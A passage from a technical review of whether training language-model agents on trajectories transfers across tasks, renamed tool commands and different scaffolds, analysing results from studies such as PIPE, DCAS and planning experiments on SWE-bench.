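- In method generation, the model gets the file without the method's body, along with a description of what the method does, and writes the body.
- In completion, it gets the file up to about halfway through the method and writes the rest.
- In repair, it gets a file with one damaged method and the resulting error trace, and has to find the method and return a correct version.

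Django's own tests check whether the answer is right. The researchers added 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In all four evaluations, the model had a single reply and no tools. The table shows how much each model's score changed from its base model's, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
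| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2E-Gym 32B | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2E-Gym 7B | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10, although all seven models had improved by 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, the task most like fixing an issue. Twenty-eight coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence that training did harm, but better evidence that it brought no general improvement.

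SWE-agent-LM-7B scored 5.9% on method generation, down from its base model's 52.9%, mostly because of formatting errors. The model wrapped its answers in the kind of tags it had learned to use as an agent, which the test program could not read. This happened on 113 methods that the base model had got right, and another 54 answers had faulty indentation. Together these roughly match the net loss of 169 methods. The 32B model trained on the same kind of data kept to the required format and scored slightly higher than its base model, so it seems to have learned the agent's format without losing the ordinary one.

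Only SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes ignored the required format, and these two account for 87% of the net fall on the Django tasks. The other five models followed the format, but their scores rose in 9 comparisons and fell in 11, with an average change of −1.2 points. Format errors therefore don't explain why these five failed to improve. Across all seven models, 52.8% of the answers that went from right to wrong on the Django tasks contained mistakes other than format errors, such as code that ran but failed a test.

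Gains from fine-tuning on data other than agent trajectories can fail to transfer too. Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models separately on 3,180 examples of each Django task. All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tests, scores rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13, even though the Django tasks all came from the same project.

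The study has several weaknesses. Each model answered each question once, with randomness turned off, and a change of 2.5 points is only nine methods out of 359. Six of the seven models started from Qwen2.5-Coder. The seventh, DeepSWE-Preview, started from Qwen3-32B and is the only one whose scores rose more often than they fell. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which may disturb other abilities less than imitation does, but one model isn't enough to show that, especially when it also started from a different base.

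One-shot coding doesn't use most of what an agent learns, such as searching a repository, running tests and revising a patch. Agent training transferred little to one-shot coding in these results, but it could still transfer to other tasks that also require tools and many steps.

Shibaev and colleagues tested this on a small scale with method generation. They ran the two SWE-agent-LM models and their base models in the SWE-agent scaffold, with access to the Django repository and a limit of ten steps. The agents received the path to the file but had to open it themselves.

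| Model | Single reply | Scaffold, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Inside the scaffold, both trained models did much better than their base models on a task other than fixing issues, so the skill of working as an agent carried over. But the base models could already write most of these methods when given the file directly. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about what its base model scored in a single reply. On this task, training mostly let the model use an existing ability inside the scaffold. The researchers did not test the base model with 75 steps, so its lower score inside the scaffold may come partly from having fewer steps.

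### From one agent domain to another

Results on transfer between kinds of agent task are more encouraging. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) converts existing datasets, including SWE-Gym, into a common format so that researchers can train on all of them together. It reports gains in coding, web browsing, research questions and general tool use, and better results from the pooled data than from individual datasets. However, the pool includes trajectories from each domain, so these results don't show that training in one domain helps in another. The pool is also likely to be larger than any single dataset in it, so the advantage may come from quantity as well as variety.

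*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tests whether training on trajectories from software repositories improves terminal work. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 trajectories they generated from 1,464 repositories. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 47.8% to 50.6% in the Claude Code scaffold and from 46.2% to 49.4% in Terminus2-XML. Because the score rose in both, the gain probably doesn't depend on one scaffold. But each gain amounts to fewer than three of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and is about as large as the variation reported for the model before fine-tuning (2.0 and 3.9 points). The two domains are also close, since software agents do much of their work in a terminal. The researchers did not test whether terminal trajectories help with software repair.

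Two papers from August 2026 describe transfer between less similar kinds of task. They use the same collection of office tasks, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes the collection, which has 363 training tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. None of the tasks involves software engineering.

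*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that training on this collection raised a model's score from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores improved overall on all five outside benchmarks, but the researchers caution that the benchmarks are correlated and don't treat this as a formal test. The software scores also come from single attempts, and the Terminal-Bench 2 gain again amounts to only two or three tasks.

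On BFCL-V4, a test of tool calling, scores rose by about five points on the agentic and multi-turn parts but fell slightly on the "Non-Live" part and on the test for hallucinated tool calls. Like the Django results, this suggests that training on long tasks helps mainly with other long tasks. The office tasks contain no software engineering, so the gain on SWE-bench Pro is unlikely to come from new knowledge about code. Better working habits and recovery from errors are more plausible sources.

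## How much of the gain is tied to the tool format and scaffold?

A model trained on trajectories sees the same command names and scaffold thousands of times, so part of its higher score may depend on them. Researchers have tested this by renaming the commands and changing nothing else, or by moving the trained model to a different scaffold. The share of the gain that survives ranges from none to more than 90%, depending on the environment. The result also depends heavily on how well the untrained model performs after the same change, which published comparisons often leave out.

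### Renaming the commands

Fu, He and colleagues tested reworded actions in only one game, ALFWorld. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a general method called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) and applied it to 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from the AgentGym collection.

A small program between the agent and the environment replaces the command names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's commands back for the environment, so the tasks, the effects of each action and the scoring stay the same. In one version, the new names are synonyms, such as `find` for `search` and `press` for `click` in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the other, they are meaningless symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. Both versions keep the descriptions of what the commands do, and an agent that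 uses an old name gets an error message.

All three AgentLM models, which *AgentTuning* trained on AgentBench trajectories, fell almost to zero on the renamed shop. The 13-billion-parameter model (labelled 14B in the score table) fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

Error messages did little to help. Gu and colleagues show a WebShop run in which the agent wrote `click[delft]`, received a message to use `press` instead, and then wrote `click[xx-large]`. They also trained four models themselves on AgentGym's trajectories. When synonyms replaced the commands in ScienceWorld, these models used an old command between 3.7 and 13.2 times per task on average, compared with at most 0.15 times before training.

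The effect of renaming varied widely, even among models with the same training. On a database task, renaming left the 13B AgentLM model at about 38%, while the 70B model dropped from 42% to 2% with synonyms and 13% with symbols. Scores also fell for some models with no trajectory training. GPT-5 mini went from 36.2 to about 1 on AgentBench's WebShop with symbols, so the new names can make a task harder even for a model that was never trained on the old ones.

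### The surviving share

A fair measure therefore has to compare the trained model with the untrained one under the same change. Let T and U be the scores of the trained and untrained models on the original task, and T′ and U′ their scores after the change. Then

surviving share = (T′ − U′) / (T − U)

A share of 100% means training helps as much after the change as before it. Gu and colleagues publish all four scores for the models they trained on AgentGym but not this share, so the percentages below are calculated from their scores, with the synonym and symbol versions averaged. For Qwen3-8B on WebShop, the share is (82.57 − 13.93) / (86.41 − 10.76) = 68.64 / 75.65, or about 91%. On ScienceWorld, it is (63.31 − 53.04) / (86.16 − 60.08) = 10.27 / 26.08, or about 39%.

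| Qwen3-8B | Original, before → after training | Renamed, before → after training | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 | 91% |
| BabyAI | 46.8 → 79.9 | 64.6 → 81.9 | 52% |
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 39% |
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 | −250% |

All four trained models keep 85% to 93% of their gain on WebShop and 30% to 46% on ScienceWorld.

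An average over environments would hide this difference and could be meaningless. The average for the four rows above is −17%, although training still helped after the change in three of them. The ALFWorld figure dominates the average because the original gain there was only 5 points, or 10 tasks out of 200. The more important result in that row is that the trained model did worse than the untrained one once the names changed, which happened with three of the four models on ALFWorld.

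On BabyAI, the trained model scored slightly higher after the renaming, so its score clearly didn't depend on the old names. Its surviving share is only 52% because the untrained model did much better with the new names. The share can also mislead in the other direction. If training lowers a score and the loss persists after the renaming, the formula divides one negative number by another and gives a positive share.

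Gu and colleagues suggest that so much of the gain survives on WebShop and so little on ScienceWorld because of the number of commands. AgentGym's WebShop has two commands and 3,930 training trajectories, while ScienceWorld has 26 commands and 2,120 trajectories. They argue that with fewer examples of each command, a model is more likely to memorise strings than to learn what the commands do. This would also fit the AgentLM models' collapse on WebShop, since their training data had only 351 WebShop trajectories. But those models started from the older Llama 2, which could equally be the reason, and nobody has varied the number of trajectories while keeping the model fixed.

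A gain that persists after renaming isn't necessarily a general skill. Renaming `click` doesn't change the shop's layout or the usual order of steps, so a model that had memorised a routine for this particular shop could still follow it.

### Measuring the preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for every command and counted which ones they used. Their measure, Interface Reliance (IR), is

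IR = exp( (1/K) · Σₖ ln[ (nₖ(old) + α) / (nₖ(new) + α) ] )

Here K is the number of tasks, nₖ(old) and nₖ(new) are the numbers of times the agent used old and new names in task k, and α is a small constant, usually 1, that prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means the agent used the old names about three times as often as the new ones in a typical task.

Suppose an agent uses old names 7 times and new names 0 times in one task, 3 times and 1 time in a second, and 0 times and 1 time in a third. With α = 1, the ratios are 8, 2 and 0.5. Their product is 8, so the IR is the cube root of 8, which is 2. The ordinary average would be 3.5, because it gives the first task far more influence. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they used first, so a single long task can produce a very large ratio, and the logarithm keeps such tasks from dominating the result.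 The researchers run every task with both orders of the names in the instructions to cancel any effect of order.

Training raised IR sharply in some environments. On ScienceWorld, it rose from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. On AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the 13B AgentLM model had an IR of 15.5. On the word-guessing game Wordle, IR stayed close to 1 for every model.

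However, an agent with a low IR may still depend on the old names. The 13B AgentLM model has an IR of 1.00 on WebShop, yet its score there collapses when the old names stop working. IR measures which names an agent prefers when both work, not whether it can manage with the new ones alone. An agent that always used the name listed first would also get an IR of 1, because the two listing orders cancel out.

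IR is more useful alongside the scores on renamed tasks. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentTuning's trajectories for eight passes and tested it after each one. On the database task, the ordinary score rose early in training while the renamed scores fell and IR rose. Someone watching only the ordinary score would have seen steady progress and might have stopped at a checkpoint that depended heavily on the old names. With further training, the renamed scores recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker on a Linux command task, and on ScienceWorld the gap between old and new names lasted through all eight passes, so longer training can't be relied on to remove the dependence.

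### Falls on the original tasks

Training on trajectories sometimes lowered scores even when the researchers changed nothing else. The clearest cases are Wordle and Maze, a text game in which the agent must find its way to a target.

| Score before → after training | Maze | Wordle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 → 4 | 4 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 → 8 | 44 → 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 → 16 | 88 → 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 → 32 | 100 → 32 |

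Maze and Wordle have only 25 test tasks each, so the small differences mean little, but Qwen3-14B went from solving all 25 to solving 8 in both games. The training data included 215 Maze and 955 Wordle trajectories in the same format, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason for the drop. Gemma 3 12B similarly fell from 85% to 15% on 20 questions about films.

The cause is unclear. Both games reward careful deduction from the results so far, and the model may have learned to imitate thoughts that were shorter or worse than its own. Only a few of the roughly 14,000 training trajectories were Maze examples, so training on other tasks may also have hurt performance on that game. A fine-tuned score isn't always a model's best. An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B would have underestimated the model by 68 points on both games.

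### Changing the whole scaffold

A new scaffold changes the instructions, the tools and the stopping rule as well as the tool names. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four software-repair models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, along with the two base models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its software intercepts the messages between a scaffold and its usual model and redirects them to another model, so even Claude Code, a closed commercial scaffold, can run an open model.

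The table gives each trained model's score and, in brackets, its difference in points from its base model in the same scaffold. The differences are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
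| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius's model | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model's scores across scaffolds. They conclude that fine-tuned models do substantially worse outside the scaffold they trained in, while models that weren't fine-tuned don't. SWE-Lego, which trained on OpenHands trajectories, scores 52.6% in OpenHands and 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, an apparent loss of 15 points.

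The dependence on scaffold looks milder when trained models are compared with their base models. SWE-Lego's base, Qwen3-32B, resolves only 8.0% of the issues in mini-swe-agent, so training adds more there than in OpenHands, and 125% of the OpenHands gain survives. In Claude Code, 89% survives. Nebius's model, also trained in OpenHands, keeps less of its gain, with 78% surviving in Claude Code, 33% in OpenCode and 26% in mini-swe-agent. Trained models beat their bases in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

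The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser can't read, and most of its runs contain no valid action. Its score of 8.4% is therefore a poor measure of how well it can repair software.

Thangarajah and colleagues support their interpretation with the gap between each model's scores on its best and worst scaffolds. The gap is 21.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but 28 to 44 points for the trained models. However, models with higher scores have more room to vary. Qwen3-32B's best score is 3.6 times its worst, a larger ratio than for SERA (2.1), Nebius's model (2.4) or Nex-N1 (3.3).

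The exact differences are also uncertain for other reasons. The trained models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, which may have used more favourable settings, while the researchers ran the other three scaffolds themselves. SERA and Nex-N1 also failed in Claude Code until the researchers adjusted how the models handle long contexts. The researchers attribute the drops mainly to differences in planning, but acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effects of tool format and context length.

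### Scaffolds also matter without training

Changing the scaffold can shift a model's score as much as many training gains do. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot. The range seems narrower for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% in the minimal mini-swe-agent and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands.

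*ReCreate* (2026) ran one fixed model in five scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold, 184 in at least one, and only 52 in all five. The paper treats the 37 issues solved only in other scaffolds as ability that the best scaffold failed to bring out. Repeated attempts in a single scaffold would probably have solved some of these too, since each attempt is another chance to succeed by luck.

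A better scaffold can also help more than any mismatch with training hurts. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) trained a model for office and personal-assistant tasks. In a simple scaffold, the model solved 59.6% of the tasks in the Claw-Eval benchmark at least once in three attempts. Switching to a stronger scaffold, ZeroClaw, at test time raised this to 73.9%.

### Training in one scaffold or several

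In several experiments, training in the test scaffold worked best, but training in another scaffold still helped. *SKT* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from either OpenCode or DeepAgents, then tested each version in both scaffolds on two benchmarks. Models trained in the other scaffold beat the original model in all four comparisons, by 4.35 to 9.86 points, and models trained in the same scaffold did better still. Because the tasks and test settings were the same throughout, these results isolate the effect of the scaffold better than a comparison of models from different developers would.

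The choice of training scaffold may matter too. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that midtraining on more trajectories steadily improved performance within a scaffold, but transfer between scaffolds was limited. Training on OpenHands trajectories transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent trajectories transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The report suggests that models trained in a scaffold highly specialised for software repair learn habits that are less useful elsewhere. Qwen3-Coder-Next itself learned from trajectories in six scaffolds.

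Training on varied formats doesn't completely solve the problem. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats, but it gained 27.6 points in Claude Code and fewer than 8 in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report, however, finds that the same model performs well across scaffolds, and says this is consistent with the variety of tools and formats in its training data. The report has no comparison with a version trained on less varied data, so it can't show that variety was the cause.

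Reinforcement learning may tie a model less closely to its scaffold than imitation does. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares the two methods on 30-billion-parameter models, using a scaffold that neither had trained in. The model trained by imitation produced a valid submission for 17.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.9% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. A submission can be valid without being good, so this is mostly evidence that imitation damaged the ability to finish a task in the required form.

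*Harness-S* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning on several variants of one scaffold. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two scaffolds it had not trained on. It even beat a model trained on a fixed mixture of scaffolds. But it scored lower in both than in the scaffold it trained on.

### Fixing the format without training

If much of a gain comes from producing valid tool calls, an evaluator could get that part without training by using constrained decoding. At each step, this method blocks every token that would break the required syntax.

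Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, applied the method to general chat models. Their program tracks which part of a tool call the model is writing and which tokens may come next. It removed all syntax errors and raised Mistral-Instruct's accuracy in using tools from 0% to 52%, about the same as ToolLLM, a model fine-tuned to use tools. Mistral-Instruct therefore had a substantial ability to use tools that its original score didn't reflect and that needed no training to bring out.

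ToolLLM may still have learned more than syntax. Constrained decoding also improved ToolLLM, so a fair comparison would give both models the constraint. Choosing and filling in a tool call is also much simpler than a long repair, where an agent has to keep track of what it has tried.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a format constraint listing ten tool names may remove the option of calling no tool, which is sometimes the right choice. If the answer has to begin with a tool name, the constraint can also leave the model no room to reason first. The paper therefore tests the same prompt in three ways: with space for an explanation, with free text that stops after one line, and with a forced choice on the first line. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the constraint from that of the shorter answer.

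Lenient parsing would be an even simpler control. If the program in PIPE accepted both old and new names, using an old name out of habit would not count as an error. Gu and colleagues accept both names when they measure IR, but they report only which names the agents chose, so we don't know how much the scores would recover. Similar tests could translate SWE-Lego's tool calls into a format OpenCode's parser accepts, or ignore the stray tags in Shibaev and colleagues' Django experiment.

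Examples in the prompt can help too, as they did in Ferraz and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment. But such examples show the agent both how to do the task and how to write its commands, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of the format.

The closest test on long software tasks comes from *CoTrace* (2026), which trained a model for terminal work and then tried it on SWE-bench Lite. In mini-swe-agent, the base model resolved 34.7% of the 300 issues, while the version trained by imitation resolved 24.7%. The trained version ended 155 of its runs without a patch, a failure much like the empty patches that Pan and colleagues counted. *CoTrace* then ran each model, unchanged, in a scaffold adapted to it. There, the trained version resolved 35.0% of the issues and ended 64 runs without a patch.

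The base model gained much less from its own adapted scaffold, reaching 37.3%. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 10.0 points to 2.3, so most of the apparent damage from training came from a poor fit with mini-swe-agent. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning, beat the base model in both settings, with 36.7% in mini-swe-agent and 41.0% in its adapted scaffold. The adapted scaffolds may have helped with more than the format of the commands, so this experiment doesn't show how much a better parser alone would have recovered.

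## Does training improve planning, and where does the planning come from?

Trained agents perform worse in unfamiliar scaffolds, and Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of this loss to planning. They distinguish explicit planning, in which the agent writes out a plan before acting, from implicit planning, which is the order and size of the steps it takes without a written plan. In their experiments, giving a software agent a plan from a stronger model raised its score by 15 points, and training on 576 trajectories raised it by 10. Neither result isolates the effect of planning from other causes. Studies of reinforcement learning suggest that training mainly helps agents recover from mistakes.

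### Plans written by other models

Thangarajah and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified. To measure the value of a plan, they kept Claude Code as the scaffold and changed only the model that wrote the plan. The planner explored the code without editing it and wrote a repair plan of at most eight steps. The Qwen model then had up to 100 turns to carry it out.

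| Source of the plan | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The Qwen model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two figures for Opus come from different settings. In the higher-scoring one, Claude Code could pass small subtasks to lighter models.

Thangarajah and colleagues credit the 15-point gain solely to the quality of the plan. But the planner may spend up to 500 turns exploring the code, so its plan can include the location of the fault. For the `parse_duration` bug, a plan might be to reproduce the error, find the function, edit it and run the tests, a strategy that would suit almost any issue. A plan that instead gave the file and the cause of the bug (the loop stops after the first unit of time) would leave the agent little to work out. A fairer test of strategy would give the Qwen model either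 the location alone or a general strategy alone, but the researchers tried neither.

The extra turns also make the 5.4-point gain from the model's own plan harder to interpret. The model has 100 turns for both reading and repairing when it works without a plan, but it gets up to 500 more turns for reading when it writes one. The extra reading might have helped even if the model had written nothing down.

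Comparisons between planners are fairer because they all had the same limits. The 480-billion-parameter Qwen model is 16 times the size of the model that carried out the plans, yet the smaller model resolved only five more issues with Qwen's plans than with its own. Only the Claude models' plans produced the large improvement. Sonnet's plans also did better than Opus's, although Opus is the stronger model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit, and so easier for a small model to follow, or may suit Claude Code better. The difference is only 1.8 to 3.6 points, so it could also be due to chance.

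Even a good planner can't make up for a weaker model's execution. Opus 4.5 resolves 76.8% of the issues when it does all the work itself in mini-swe-agent, about 20 points more than the Qwen model resolved using Opus's plans.

Thangarajah and colleagues also point out that 15 points is more than the 8.4 points that SWE-Lego's model loses when it moves from OpenHands to Claude Code. They infer that unfamiliar planning conventions could account for a substantial part of that loss. But the comparison shows only that a better plan could make up for the loss. A larger model might make up for the loss too, but that wouldn't mean the original model's size had caused it.

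They also cite *From Plan to Action* (2026) as evidence for the claim that plan quality and adherence are the main drivers of success. That study measures adherence, including whether agents carry out the phases of a plan given in their instructions and keep them in order. It reports that following the standard plan helped every agent resolve more issues. But an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully, so these measures are weak evidence about plan quality. Adherence was also 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, which has more complex tasks. Hard issues may make agents both abandon the plan and fail, in which case adherence would correlate with success even if the plan made no difference.

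### Training on planning turns

Thangarajah and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to plan. They had GLM-4.7, a strong open model, attempt real GitHub issues in Claude Code, first planning and then repairing. They kept 576 successful trajectories and trained one version of the Qwen model on the planning turns alone and another on the whole trajectories.

| Training | Score without a plan | Score with its own plan |
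|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Training on planning turns alone added 11 points even when the model wrote no plan. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to plan implicitly. Only the version trained on whole trajectories did better with a written plan than without one, which they take as evidence that it had also learned to use a plan.

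Familiarity with Claude Code could explain the same gain. The 576 trajectories supplied 14,162 planning turns, or about 25 each, and most of these were presumably searches and file reads on the way to a plan. Training on them exposes a model to thousands of valid tool calls in Claude Code's format, along with Claude Code's instructions and the way it returns results. The definition of implicit planning is also broad enough to cover how the agent sequences its tool calls, when it stops exploring and how it recovers from failures, so almost any improvement in how the agent works would count as better planning.

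The contrast between the two trained versions is also uncertain. If a fifth of the issues change outcome between two runs, the difference between the runs' scores has a standard error of about two points. The 3.0-point gain from a written plan in one version and the 0.6-point loss in the other could then easily be chance.

Both trained versions benefited less from their own plans than the untrained model, which gained 5.4 points. The benefit of self-planning narrowed after training in Claude Code, although Thangarajah and colleagues write that it widens. Perhaps the trained model already explores the code well enough without a separate planning phase.

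A direct check would be to train on the same amount of GLM-4.7's work without planning turns. Thangarajah and colleagues leave this control to future work, along with training on deliberately worsened plans and on trajectories from stronger models. The closest comparison is Nebius's model, which trained on OpenHands trajectories with no separate planning phase and still gained 19.2 points in Claude Code. It started from a weaker Qwen model, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but it shows that a model can improve a great deal in that scaffold without training on written plans.

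### The same model in other scaffolds

If training taught a general planning skill, much of the gain should remain in scaffolds absent from the training data. Thangarajah and colleagues tested the version trained on whole trajectories in two such scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Without a plan, before → after training | With its own plan, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
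| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

Without a plan, the gains were 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent, so the surviving shares were 16% and 38%. When the model used its own plan both before and after training, the shares were 26% and 68%. The paper emphasises larger gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points, but these compare the trained model using a plan with the untrained model using none, so they combine the effects of training and test-time planning.

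Thangarajah and colleagues argue that the model learned a structural skill, which helps most in scaffolds whose conventions resemble those of the training scaffold. But the model gained more in mini-swe-agent, which has no planning phase, than in OpenCode, which has one, as Claude Code does. OpenCode's higher starting score may have left less room to improve, and either gain could be partly chance. The main evidence for implicit planning is the gain from training on planning turns alone, but the researchers tested that version only in Claude Code. Testing it in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent would have been especially informative.

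The model's skills carried over to a newer release of Claude Code, where it scored 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one, slightly better than in the release it trained on. We can't calculate the gain from training in the newer release because we have no score for the untrained model there.

### Latent or imported?

If training improves planning, the model may already have been able to plan and needed only practice using that ability as an agent, or it may have learned from GLM-4.7 how to approach a repair. Several experiments could help tell these cases apart.

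| Experiment | Expected result if planning was latent | Expected result if it came from the teacher | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts by the untrained model | It solves most tasks that the trained model solves | Many of those tasks stay unsolved | Format errors can hide an ability |
| Training only on the model's own successes | Gains approach those from a teacher | Gains are small | Its successes come from easier tasks |
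| Weak and strong teachers on the same tasks | Similar gains | Larger gains from the strong teacher | Strong teachers solve harder tasks |
| Failed attempts in place of successful ones | Similar gains | Much smaller gains | Failed attempts contain many good steps |

Thangarajah and colleagues made only one attempt per issue. If the untrained Qwen model could solve 58% of the issues within eight attempts, for example, Sonnet's plans might mostly have helped it solve more reliably the issues it could already solve sometimes.

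### Repeated attempts before and after training

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared an agent's repeated attempts before and after training. They varied both the number of attempts, k, and the number of tool calls allowed in each attempt, T. If c of n recorded attempts with limit T succeed, their estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

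pass@(k, T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of 64 attempts succeed, for example, pass@8 is 1 − (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), or about 24%.

The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers questions with a single search tool. "Bridge" questions need simple planning. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent has to search for the director's name and then use that name in another search. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of the model to imitate 200 solutions they built from the dataset's annotations, and another copy by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

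| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparisons, with two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With one attempt per bridge question, the untrained model scored slightly higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead grew with further attempts. Earlier studies of mathematical reasoning found the opposite, with the untrained model catching up as the number of attempts grew.

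The numbers are very small, though. Reinforcement learning gained five bridge questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, the two models each solved three that the other missed. The contrast between the training methods is better supported. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating model missed, and the reverse happened only once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, although each method had only one training run.

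Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the model produced about 40 different search sequences before training, 15 after imitation, and 46 after reinforcement learning. An agent that repeats the same few searches gains little from more attempts, so a low pass@64 after imitation may partly reflect this loss of variety.

Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion of the agent's abilities, but they also conclude that reinforcement learning mainly reweighted strategies the model already had. Both descriptions can be true if "ability" means success within a fixed number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. Before training, the model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions, but too rarely to succeed within 64 attempts.

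There is little sign that the agent learned to plan longer searches. Its scores levelled off at two searches per question both before and after reinforcement learning. The untrained model also assigned higher probability to the trained model's search terms than to its reasoning about the results. Combining one model's searches with the other's reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points, which is within the noise.

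### Better plans or better recovery?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks: FrozenLake (a grid game), DeepCoder-MT (programming over several turns), BFCL (tool calls) and InterCode-SQL (database queries). They then reduced the number of turns the agents could take. An agent that plans better should need fewer turns, so it should keep its advantage under a tighter limit.

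The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 before training, after standard reinforcement learning with GRPO, and after a version that varied the turn limit during training.

| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the limit: before / standard / varied | Full limit: before / standard / varied |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 34.0% / 31.9% / 40.8% | 58.5% / 78.0% / 79.6% |
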